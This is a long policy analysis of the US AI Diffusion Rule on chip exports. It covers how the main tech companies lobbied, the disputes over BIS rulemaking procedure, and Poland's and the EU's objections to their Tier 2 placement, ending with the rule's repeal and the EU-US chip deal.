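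Microsoft also had a large interest in one Tier 2 country, the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025) pointed out that the company was developing data centres there with G42 and that Smith sat on G42's board.

In July 2025, after the caps had been dropped, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still warning against controls so restrictive that they would stop the company from bringing its services to other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). A year later he was still saying that people abroad would not buy American services without "certainty of supply", Fortune (2026) reported.

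### Amazon and Google

Amazon sided with Microsoft but gave much less detail. Hours after Smith published his February post, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bloomberg Television that the company shared the concern about limits on "natural allies of the US". He said those countries would need more chips, and that if American companies did not supply them, the business and the relationships would go to countries that could. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025) did not report that he proposed a specific change.

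Google's position was close to Amazon's but more cautious. On 13 March it commented to the administration on a planned national AI strategy in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Google supported the rule's security goals but warned of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and thought the effects might be counterproductive. It asked for a better-funded BIS that would use AI to monitor supply chains and process licences faster. It did not say which parts of the rule it wanted removed, but promised a fuller analysis by 15 May. Fortune (2025) summed this up as Google not liking the rule "at all", which is stronger than Google's own wording.

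Patel and colleagues had expected Google to gain from the rule, but Google complained. This suggests that even a company with no obvious problem with the percentages might not have wanted the audits and reporting that came with universal status.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning that the regulator was serving the companies it was supposed to regulate. They based this mainly on who would benefit, since the percentage limits suited those companies' existing plans and the country caps and national approvals held back their foreign rivals. Glueck offered some indirect support in January, when he wrote that government supporters of the rule were claiming to protect American hyperscalers from global competition, and replied that "we don't need a ride".

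Microsoft could benefit from the rule even though it had lobbied against it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all criticised the rule within two months of its announcement. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned on the first day that the rule would restrict American companies' data centres abroad. Smith also wanted to abolish the country caps, even though the caps would have hurt local cloud companies in Tier 2 more than Microsoft.

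The rule favoured the largest hyperscalers, but the evidence that they had captured BIS is weak, and there is a simpler explanation. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes promoting American products as one of the rule's three priorities, along with controlling the technology and gaining leverage in negotiations with other countries. BIS also had a practical reason to prefer a few large American companies, because it could supervise them more easily than hundreds of foreign ones.

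Smith's proposed revision would have suited Microsoft better than the rule itself. It would have removed the limits that might constrain Microsoft and kept the security standards, which were easy for Microsoft to support because they cost small competitors more per GPU. That does not make the revision bad policy, since secure data centres do more to prevent smuggling than a cap does.

### Why Anthropic supported the rule

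In its comment to BIS on 29 April, Anthropic wrote that it "strongly supports" the Diffusion Rule and asked the administration not to pause or delay the rule while making changes. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the government restricted them, and Anthropic expected more stockpiling, through third countries, if the rule was delayed. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published on 30 April, listed three changes.

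Anthropic wanted Tier 2 countries with good data-centre security to be able to get more chips by signing agreements with Washington. The rule already let a government double its country's cap this way, but Anthropic also raised the possibility of moving between tiers. It wanted stricter treatment for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies, these countries would have to align their export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with China's military.

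Second, Anthropic wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 GPUs for orders without a licence, though it did not propose a new number. An order of that size was worth about $40 million, and a smuggler could place several just below the limit. Glueck had dismissed the draft's version of this exemption as too small to be useful.

Third, it wanted more money for BIS, a request that both Microsoft and Google had also made in some form.

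Fortune reported in March that Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips for Tier 2. The proposals in Anthropic's April comment were more mixed. They would have made small purchases harder throughout Tier 2 but given some countries access to many more chips.

Anthropic's business helps to explain its support. It sells access to its models, so it needs chips and loses no revenue when Nvidia sells fewer of them abroad. It told BIS that a chip shortage was limiting the computing power available to American AI developers. It argued that there were too few chips and electrical components to build data centres both at home and overseas in the near term. If that was right, the caps would probably have left more chips for companies like Anthropic. Anthropic presented the shortage as a national concern, warning that within three to five years the United States might depend on data centres in other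 countries.

Anthropic also had an argument that did not depend on its own supply of chips. It expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to develop them would gain a decisive advantage. On that view, delaying China by a year or two would justify losing many chip sales. Patel and colleagues thought the controls were justified if AI would soon determine which country dominated the world, but short-sighted if its economic effects took longer to arrive.

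Commercial interest does not fully explain these positions. OpenAI needed chips as badly as Anthropic did, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with Smith on 8 May and told senators that exporting American technology was important. Amazon opposed the caps even though it had invested in Anthropic.

### Nvidia's answer to Anthropic

Nvidia responded by attacking Anthropic's claims that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic stood by its comment and replied that national security was bigger than any single company's interest.

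Both stories came from press reports that Anthropic had cited. But the woman with the fake pregnancy, in 2022, was carrying more than 200 Intel desktop processors, which have little to do with AI chips. The 2023 lobster shipment did contain Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips to China, but they were worth only $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic estimated that an H100 cost more than $23,000, so few of the 53,000 can have been leading AI chips.

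Anthropic's best evidence was a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Anthropic described it as a scheme to get Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nolan's article does not report any response from Nvidia to this case. Under the Diffusion Rule, a sale that large would have needed a licence unless the smugglers had split it among about ten buyers or spread it over several years. The case therefore supports the licence requirement and Anthropic's request for a lower limit on small orders. It does little to justify a cap on a whole country's imports, which Anthropic defended mainly by citing the shortage of chips and the risk of data centres moving overseas.

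Huang exaggerated in the other direction when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that, without significant changes, the rule would force the American chip industry to "retreat from the rest of the world". Under the rule, the industry could still have sold almost freely to 18 allies, and in large quantities to approved companies in most other countries.

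## The complaint that nobody had been consulted

American technology companies disagreed about what should replace the Diffusion Rule, but their trade associations agreed that BIS had followed the wrong process in writing it. BIS issued the rule in President Biden's last full week in office, without first publishing a proposal or asking for public comments. Poland's government complained that Washington had not told it about the rule in advance. Even a company or government that accepted limits on chip exports could object to how BIS had introduced them.

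### How BIS can make rules without asking first

Most US agencies make regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, usually gives the public a month or two to comment, and then publishes a final rule with its responses to the main objections. Companies that the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency skipped a step or ignored a serious objection.

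An agency that issues an interim final rule takes comments after publishing the binding text. Most agencies need a good reason to do this, such as an emergency. The agency can revise the rule in response to comments, but the rule stays in force even if it never does. Glueck, the Oracle executive, compared the term to "jumbo shrimp" and called such a rule "every bit final", which accurately describes its legal force.

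When BIS issues export controls, it can skip the proposal, the public comments and the usual wait before a rule takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from these requirements of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The exemption also covers the 1946 Act's chapter on judicial review, so a company cannot use that Act to ask a court whether BIS ignored its objections. The president must still notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any change to the export regulations, and explain the reasons for it.

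The usual argument for the exemption is that buyers would stock up if they saw a public proposal first. Anthropic worried that delaying the Diffusion Rule would also give them time to stock up.

Because the exemption meant that BIS did not have to publish a proposal, BIS also did not have to study the rule's effect on small businesses, and it did not do so. It estimated that the worldwide licensing system would produce 800 additional filings, of types that took an average of 90 minutes or less. That comes to at most 1,200 hours of paperwork.

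### The letters

The industry knew the rule was coming. Glueck was working from a draft in December 2024, and Reuters reported on the plan that month. Grant reports in *Cantwell, Cruz* that on 19 December Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked the administration to slow down and let the affected companies review the restrictions. Semafor quoted their warning against "draconian restrictions". They led the Senate Commerce Committee, which is not one of the two committees the president has to notify.

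The next day five trade associations wrote to Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser. In the letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they complained of a lack of "meaningful and substantive stakeholder engagement". They had also heard that the government was classifying the rule as "not economically significant", although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. They sent copies to both committees named in section 1762.

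Glueck was blunter on 5 January, writing that there had been "no consultation or comment period". Two days later Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing the rule in Biden's final days. The council's members included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to the Reuters report *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*.

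On 13 January, after the rule was released, Oxman's council and five other associations wrote to Biden. In their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they accused the administration of "an unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". They objected that the next administration would have to deal with any mistakes in a rule it had played no part in making. It was too late to stop the rule, so they asked Biden not to issue any more like it.

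These complaints differ slightly about what was missing. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2025), filed in April, objected that there had been no "formal industry consultation". That wording, like "meaningful and substantive" in the December letter, does not rule out informal conversations. Glueck's flat denial may therefore be overstated, though informal conversations would not have given companies a text to check.

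Congress was divided. On 2 January the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China wrote to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, to support the framework and ask for strict limits on dealings with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025).

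The press office of Poland's digital ministry said on 15 January that the matter had "never been the subject of any consultations" with it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, added that the United States had not informed Poland of its decision. American rulemaking law would not have helped Poland much, since it treats a foreign government like any other member of the public. Allies expect to hear about such decisions from diplomats. After a Polish deputy foreign minister spoke to the US ambassador the same day, Poland's foreign ministry announced that Washington had promised political and technical consultations.

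### The government's answer

BIS justified the rule on national security grounds and said it had spent a year preparing it with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. It also mentioned "technical experts", without saying who employed them. There is little public record of BIS discussing the country caps with companies or allied governments. The Biden administration reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). If so, the associations were wrong to say that the next administration had played no part, although Trump's advisers may not have agreed with the rule.

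BIS's main concession was to give companies 120 days before they had to comply, which it argued would let them study the rule and comment on it first. It scheduled an online public briefing for 15 January. Officials also pointed out that Trump could change the rule, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reported.

The final rule was also less strict than the draft Glueck had described. BIS loosened the limit on small orders and gave companies 120 days to prepare, up from 60 in the draft. Both changes went in the direction the industry wanted, but it is unclear whether the complaints caused them.

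The comment period closed on 15 May, the day companies had to start complying, which limited its usefulness. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not have answered late comments before the obligations began, so the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a month early.

The delay also weakened the argument for secrecy. Buyers in most countries could go on importing chips without a licence until 15 May, which gave them four months to stock up. BIS could have spent the same four months taking comments on a proposal. The most likely reason it did not is that Biden was leaving office. A proposal would have taken effect only if Trump's officials chose to finish it, whereas an interim final rule would bind companies unless those officials stopped it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Biden's team wanted to force its successors to work from its plan.

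### Lawful, and less unusual than the letters claimed

The associations came close to calling the procedure unlawful when they wrote that agencies were not "following federal rulemaking processes". But section 1762 exempted BIS from those processes, and the associations did not accuse BIS in either letter of failing to notify the two committees.

Their point about economic significance was stronger as criticism than as a legal argument. The $200 million threshold came from an executive order, which cannot override an exemption that Congress has written into a statute. BIS did label the published rule a "significant regulatory action", but that category is broader than "economically significant". The narrower classification would have required BIS to estimate the rule's costs more fully, and BIS would have benefited from doing so because it could offer only a count of filings.

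A lawsuit would have been difficult in any case. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. The 2018 Act calls for export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS cited those words to justify the 120-day delay. A company could have argued that an unexpected 200-page rule met none of these standards, but it would have struggled to find a court willing to decide the question.

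BIS had used interim final rules for its chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, so the claim that it had broken with precedent is wrong about the form of the rule. The associations had complained that the December rule took effect immediately, and 120 days was generous by comparison. The October 2023 rule responded to comments on the 2022 one, which shows that BIS could take account of comments after issuing a rule, though it took a year to do so.

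The rule's reach was new, however. Warning an adversary in advance defeats the purpose of a control, but many of the countries under the new caps were friendly, and the rule depended on their governments and companies to guard the chips. Consulting them would have been much more useful, and much less risky, than warning an adversary. The critics' strongest argument was that BIS could have consulted these countries, since Section 1762 allowed it to skip consultation but did not require it to.

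The Trump administration has continued to use the exemption. In September 2025 BIS issued an interim final rule extending its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but later suspended it. When BIS prolonged the suspension in November 2026, it cited section 1762 and put off considering public comments until a future rulemaking, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule the same month also took effect before the public could comment.

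### What the comments contained

The docket had 67 comments by mid-May 2025, which is few for a worldwide licensing system. Some companies may have seen little point in commenting once BIS announced on 13 May that it would drop the rule.

SIA's comment is the best evidence that consultation would have improved the rule, because SIA identified problems unrelated to whether caps were wise. One came from a second rule, which BIS published on 16 January. That rule presumed that most advanced chips leaving foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, were restricted data-centre chips. A chip may cross several borders as companies cut, package and test it. SIA warned that the chip's computing power could count against a country's cap at every stage, so a country with large packaging plants could exceed its cap even if it kept none of the chips.

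BIS had written an exception for chip manufacturing that might have covered much of this traffic. But SIA found that the exception left out repair and refurbishment, so companies would have needed a licence to repair chips they could manufacture without one. SIA also found that BIS had defined "ultimate consignee", a standard term in export law, in a way that conflicted with the existing definition. If BIS had consulted chip companies, their lawyers could probably have caught these mistakes in a few weeks.

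SIA also objected that the caps gave companies a reason to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. It wanted BIS to use its existing country groups instead of inventing new tiers, and complained that "more than twenty" NATO allies were in Tier 2. The correct number was 19, since 13 of the alliance's 32 members, including the United States, were in Tier 1.

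Foreign industry also submitted comments to the docket. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies in Europe, expressed concern in a response dated 9 May about a rule from "the last days" of the Biden administration. Four days later, with two days of the comment period left, BIS announced that it would drop the rule, so it cannot have waited to consider all the comments. It never issued a revised Diffusion Rule that took them into account.

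### Easy to stop, slow to repeal

Axios' *What's next for global AI export controls* (2025) reported on the day of the announcement that companies saw the 120 days as a chance to get the rule reversed under Trump. The timing helped them because no company had yet had to comply when the new administration acted in May, and section 1762 allowed BIS to repeal the rule as quickly as it had issued it.

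Yet the formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to an official agenda entry, that rule would have rescinded "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issued a simpler framework. Replacing the Diffusion Rule was evidently harder than refusing to enforce it. Meanwhile, companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied, particularly where it had restated older BIS guidance, as Morrison Foerster noted.

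BIS made a procedural mistake of its own. Section 1762 does not exempt it from the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress 60 days to reject them by a special procedure. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Act applied to the press release in which BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department replied that BIS had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion.

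GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluding on 12 May 2026 that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation was a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The department had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which GAO took as confirmation that companies' obligations had changed. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a rule, and BIS did not begin enforcing the regulation.

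The Diffusion Rule's late timing made it easier to stop, but does not explain why Trump's officials wanted to stop it. BIS issued the foundry rule the same week, also as an interim final rule, yet the Trump administration kept the foundry rule and tightened it in November 2026.

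## Poland and a divided European Union

BIS put ten of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. The list in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) shows that the 17 were the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Poland, by far the largest of the 17, began lobbying American diplomats the day after the announcement.

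### Why the split was a problem for the EU

The EU is a single market, where goods cross internal borders without customs checks and a company from one member country should be able to do business in the others on equal terms. Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, gave the example of a buyer in Germany who takes chips to Austria, and asked whether the importer would have to apply for a licence. Under US rules the importer almost certainly would have, unless an exception applied, because BIS also controls shipments between foreign countries. But without customs checks at the border, BIS would have depended on companies to police themselves, and an Austrian firm that followed the rules would have been at a disadvantage to one that brought in chips from Germany without a licence.

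The rule also applied according to a company's nationality, so a Polish company in Germany would have needed a licence where a German company would not. EU law does not bind the United States, but the single market exists to prevent this kind of unequal treatment.

EU members also buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking. It had commissioned nine by January 2025, and Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that five of them were in Tier 2 countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more planned for Greece, Poland and Hungary would also be in Tier 2 countries. All of these machines rely on American GPUs. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, warned that even a site with its chips already in place would need new ones within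 three years.

In December 2024 the EU chose its first seven "AI factories", which let researchers and companies use supercomputers for AI. The European Commission (2025) valued them at €1.5 billion. Two of the hosts, Luxembourg and Greece, were in Tier 2. Finland, another host, was in Tier 1, but its partners included Poland, Czechia and Estonia, which were in Tier 2.

Remote access would have softened the effect of the limits, since Polish laboratories could have used a supercomputer in Finland. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, told parliament in February that the science ministry was putting €10 million into LUMI AI, a supercomputer planned for Finland in 2026. He also described plans for AI factories in Kraków and Poznań (Standerski 2025). Under the Diffusion Rule, more Tier 2 countries might have chosen to pay for machines in Finland or Germany. That would have given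 their researchers computing power but concentrated Europe's AI infrastructure in the countries that already had most of it.

The caps were probably too high to stop any of these public projects. Each of the 17 countries could have imported about 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, or 850,000 in total. Davies cited a report that Microsoft, one of the largest buyers in the world, had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2024. However, the countries could not pool their caps, so Poland could not have used any of Malta's unused allowance.

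### The Commission's response

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on the day of the announcement with *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Virkkunen, responsible for technology, and Šefčovič, responsible for trade, said they were concerned about the restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that it was in America's interest to sell the EU chips without limits, because the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They said they had already complained to Biden's officials and looked forward to dealing with Trump's.

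The statement contained no threat. The EU had one possible source of leverage in ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of some machines American chip companies depend on. Hoos raised the idea of using this leverage but warned that doing so could badly damage or destroy one of Europe's own leading companies.

Virkkunen was blunter in private. Standerski (2025) wrote in a reply to a member of the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, that Virkkunen had called Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, to express deep concern. Virkkunen told Standerski that discriminating between member states was incompatible with the single market and that the EU expected Washington to treat all 27 as Tier 1.

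The technology industry agreed with the commissioners. On 14 January DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opened its reaction in almost the same words, then added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. It proposed a new EU-US council on critical and dual-use (civilian and military) technology. The council might have been useful in the long run, but it was not going to be set up and settle the problem by 15 May. In its formal comment that month, DIGITALEUROPE simply urged the new administration to abandon its predecessor's approach.

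On the evening of 11 February, members of the European Parliament questioned Virkkunen about the rule. They argued that it endangered the single market and the EU's common approach to AI. They had scheduled the debate without a resolution, so the Parliament did not vote or take a formal position.

The same day, Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) reported in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that the Commission was trying to coordinate a single European response. It was collecting written comments from the member states and had asked them to keep it informed of their own talks with Washington. The request made sense because a country that negotiated its own way into Tier 1 would have had much less reason to fight for the other 16 member states outside it.

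By then the Commission had made little progress. On 19 February one of its officials told the Parliament's trade committee that "the United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice". The official said the talks were on hold because American departments were waiting for decisions on AI policy, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*.

### Poland's campaign

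Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, for the first half of 2025. In that role, it circulated a position on 28 January that called the split a dangerous precedent and encouraged the Commission to negotiate for the whole EU. Poland was also lobbying for itself, as one of the countries under a cap.

According to Standerski's reply to the Sejm, Polish officials met US embassy staff on 14 January, but the staff could not say why Poland had missed Tier 1. Two days later they met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Americans suggested that Washington might review its decision on Poland, but gave no details. Biden had four days left in office, so the suggestion meant little. After Trump's inauguration, a Polish deputy minister met a Commerce Department official responsible for Europe,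 and Polish officials discussed the rule with American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

In February Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, raised the restrictions with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Standerski disclosed this in a March interview with Reuters, the source of GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. He called Biden's decision "irresponsible" and the talks with the new administration "very constructive". Asked whether Poland might end up in Tier 1, he said there was "a big chance for that". It is hard to know what he based this on, since the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters and there is no public account of what Vance told Gawkowski.

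Promoting Poland would have been easy as a matter of regulation, but Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, told Davies that it depended on political will. He thought Trump might use the caps as leverage, for example by refusing to raise a country's cap until it met NATO's spending commitments. Such a bargain would have favoured Poland, which already spent a larger share of its economy on defence than any other NATO member. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, doubted that Trump could persuade national security officials in his own administration to trade away a security measure for concessions on EU technology regulation. She said tariffs would be easier to use.

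### Poland was using under a tenth of its cap

On 15 January, while Gawkowski was protesting, Standerski told Polish Radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit. He said the cap would not halt Polish AI that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland, 2025).

Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), two analysts at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, arrived at a similar figure in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*. They counted about 5,000 advanced GPUs in Poland, mainly at universities and research centres. Poland was even further from the cap than this figure suggests, because chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it.

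Poland's government planned to double its publicly funded computing capacity in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning*. If the whole country had doubled its capacity that year and again in 2026 and 2027, it would have gone from the equivalent of 5,000 leading GPUs to 40,000. The 35,000 it imported would still have been well short of the 50,000 limit, without counting small orders or any special allowance for approved companies.

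Poland's public funding for AI would not have bought enough chips to reach the cap. In November 2024 the government announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, some of it for a Polish language model. At $23,000 for an H100, the price Anthropic later used in its comment to BIS, the whole sum would have bought roughly 10,000 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Gawkowski also promised 4.5 billion zloty for an AI Fund. That would have bought about 47,000 GPUs, but the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* pointed out that the money was mostly EU funding Poland was going to spend anyway, and that not all of it was for AI.

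Poland had no chip shortage in 2025, and its officials mostly did not claim one. Their argument about later years was stronger. Standerski said the trouble began with "multi-year planning", since the map of tiers ran only to 2027 and a new administration might redraw it completely. He thought this would disrupt public procurement in Poland and elsewhere in Europe, according to the translations in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). A ministry planning a data centre for 2029 has to commit money years in advance, and it could not know how many chips it would be able to buy.

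Private investors had the same problem but could more easily choose another country. At the first meeting with the embassy, Polish officials warned that Tier 2 could make Poland less attractive to them. Dariusz Jemielniak, vice president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, spoke of a "silicon curtain" that might keep investment out, according to TVP World's *Poland's AI sector is lagging, experts say*. A company looking for a site in central Europe could avoid the cap by choosing eastern Germany. This concern applied regardless of how many GPUs Poland already had. It applied less to American hyperscalers, including Microsoft, which was expanding in Poland. They could have used their own worldwide status to stay outside the Polish cap.

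Polish researchers worried that the country might never build a leading model of its own. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". Wójtowicz and Zaręba thought 50,000 GPUs would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but not enough for private companies in Tier 2 countries to create leading models in the long run. BIS did intend the Diffusion Rule to have that effect, but Poland, with 5,000 GPUs, mostly in universities, was far from the frontier for unrelated reasons.

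### Poland's standing as an ally

Poland's exclusion from the group of countries that Washington trusted most seems to have hurt more than the chip limit itself, which Poland was nowhere near reaching. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had landed in "the second basket" of countries. PAP reported that Gawkowski called the decision incomprehensible and said it showed that the American administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally". Jarosław Królewski, who runs the Polish AI company Synerise, wrote that it might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

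Three Polish industry bodies made the same complaint more politely in a letter to the US embassy on 27 January. They admitted that the limits were not yet affecting any specific AI project, but feared they would harm research and defence later. Much of the Polish Information Technology Society's *A letter from the Polish ICT industry* describes Poland's record as a US ally, including fighting alongside the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, buying large quantities of American weapons, hosting American soldiers and guarding NATO's eastern flank. The signatories asked the new administration to confirm that Poland was a close ally by putting it in Tier 1.

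The Poles had a point about consistency, since the United States was selling them 32 F-35 fighter jets, which contain some of its most sensitive military technology. But a few dozen aircraft in an air force with American support are much easier to monitor than GPUs in a market where any reseller can buy them. Washington could reasonably trust the Polish military and still doubt Polish export controls. If it had doubts, it should have explained them to Poland.

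Doubling the cap by agreement with Washington would not have settled this complaint, because the cap already allowed Poland more chips than it could use and Poland would have stayed in the second group. The member of the Sejm who wrote to Standerski had asked what the ministry was doing to get the cap doubled, and whether it had prepared any controls it could show Washington as a guarantee. Standerski replied with a list of meetings and a promise to submit Poland's position by 15 May, but did not describe any controls.

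### Why BIS might have put Poland in Tier 2

No American official publicly explained Poland's placement. The American Chamber of Commerce in Poland could only quote the official criteria about technology protection and aligned "ecosystems", which it called "very vague" (AmCham Poland, 2025). The reasons for the placement therefore have to be inferred from what BIS wrote about countries in general.

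BIS may have left Poland out of Tier 1 because its AI sector is small, with only 5,000 GPUs in universities. Hmaidi called the choice of countries "baffling", but suggested that BIS might have left some out because they were less advanced in AI. She thought that reasoning short-sighted. It also does not fit the list very well, since New Zealand was in Tier 1 and Luxembourg, which had a European supercomputer and was about to get an AI factory, was not. Hoos said he could not imagine a reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg.

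Krzysztof Szczucki, another member of the Sejm, asked whether Poland had been ranked lower because it had not passed a new cybersecurity law and so had not excluded "high-risk" suppliers. In Europe, that term usually means Chinese companies such as Huawei. His explanation is plausible, because BIS wanted approved data centres to end any dependence on advanced Chinese equipment. In his reply on 2 March, Standerski (2025) described Poland's spending on cybersecurity and its cooperation with the FBI and the National Security Agency. He did not say whether the Americans had mentioned the law or the suppliers.

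Neither theory easily explains why every country that had joined the EU since 2004 was in Tier 2. Estonia, Malta and Romania are very different, and if BIS had assessed all 13 countries individually, it would have been very unlikely to fail every one. More likely, it made a broad judgement about which countries mattered most to its plans and did not think hard about how Poland would see the result.

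According to MERICS, Tier 2 was also meant to get governments to match American export controls in return for more chips. If so, Poland's placement was partly an opening offer, which would explain why BIS left room for agreements. But that makes the embassy's silence even stranger, because a government cannot meet conditions it hasn't been told about.

### The smaller members and Switzerland

Wójtowicz and Zaręba reported that several of the newer EU members criticised the split. Analysts and researchers also argued on behalf of the smaller countries. CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* argued that the Biden administration had overlooked how closely Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were aligned with the United States. Hmaidi said current demand was a poor test because a country like Portugal would not be buying large data centres yet but might be in five years. Greece had more at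 stake in the short term because it was due to get both a supercomputer and an AI factory.

Switzerland is outside the EU, so it could not rely on the Commission to negotiate for it. The Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce complained in March that "no basis has been given for the categorization", and said that the country's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, depended on the chips (Swiss AmCham, 2025). CH++, a Swiss group that campaigns on science and technology policy, called for talks with Washington. It weakened its case by claiming in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential* that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1, when only 12 were.

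In April, Switzerland's economic secretariat confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, to help it gain full access to AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* cites newspaper reports that the contract also covered any lobbying against Trump's 31% tariff on Swiss goods. The tariff was more urgent by then, since it was about to take effect and the chip caps were still a month away.

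### What Europe got after May 2025

Poland was never moved to a higher tier, because on 13 May BIS announced that it would drop the tiers. Poland was holding a presidential election, and two politicians quickly took credit for the change. Karol Nawrocki, a candidate who had just visited Washington, wrote that he had urged senior White House officials and congressional leaders to reverse the rule. The next day Gawkowski claimed the success for the government. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) sided with Nawrocki and called Gawkowski's claim false. Both men probably overstated their influence, since BIS had dropped the caps for about 150 countries at once.

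The Commission welcomed the decision. Three months later it agreed to terms on AI chips as part of a wider trade deal with Trump. In the joint statement of 21 August (European Commission, 2025), the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop the technology from leaking to other destinations. An EU official described these requirements as a key term of the deal, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

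The EU intends to buy $40 billion of advanced chips under its deal with the United States. Even at $46,000 each, twice Anthropic's price for an H100, that would pay for about 870,000 chips, slightly more than the 17 national caps combined. CNAS's *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025) called both the purchases and the security commitments provisional, and noted that the scale and timing were still open. Šefčovič presented the deal as a way to give Europe a "steady supply" of advanced chips.

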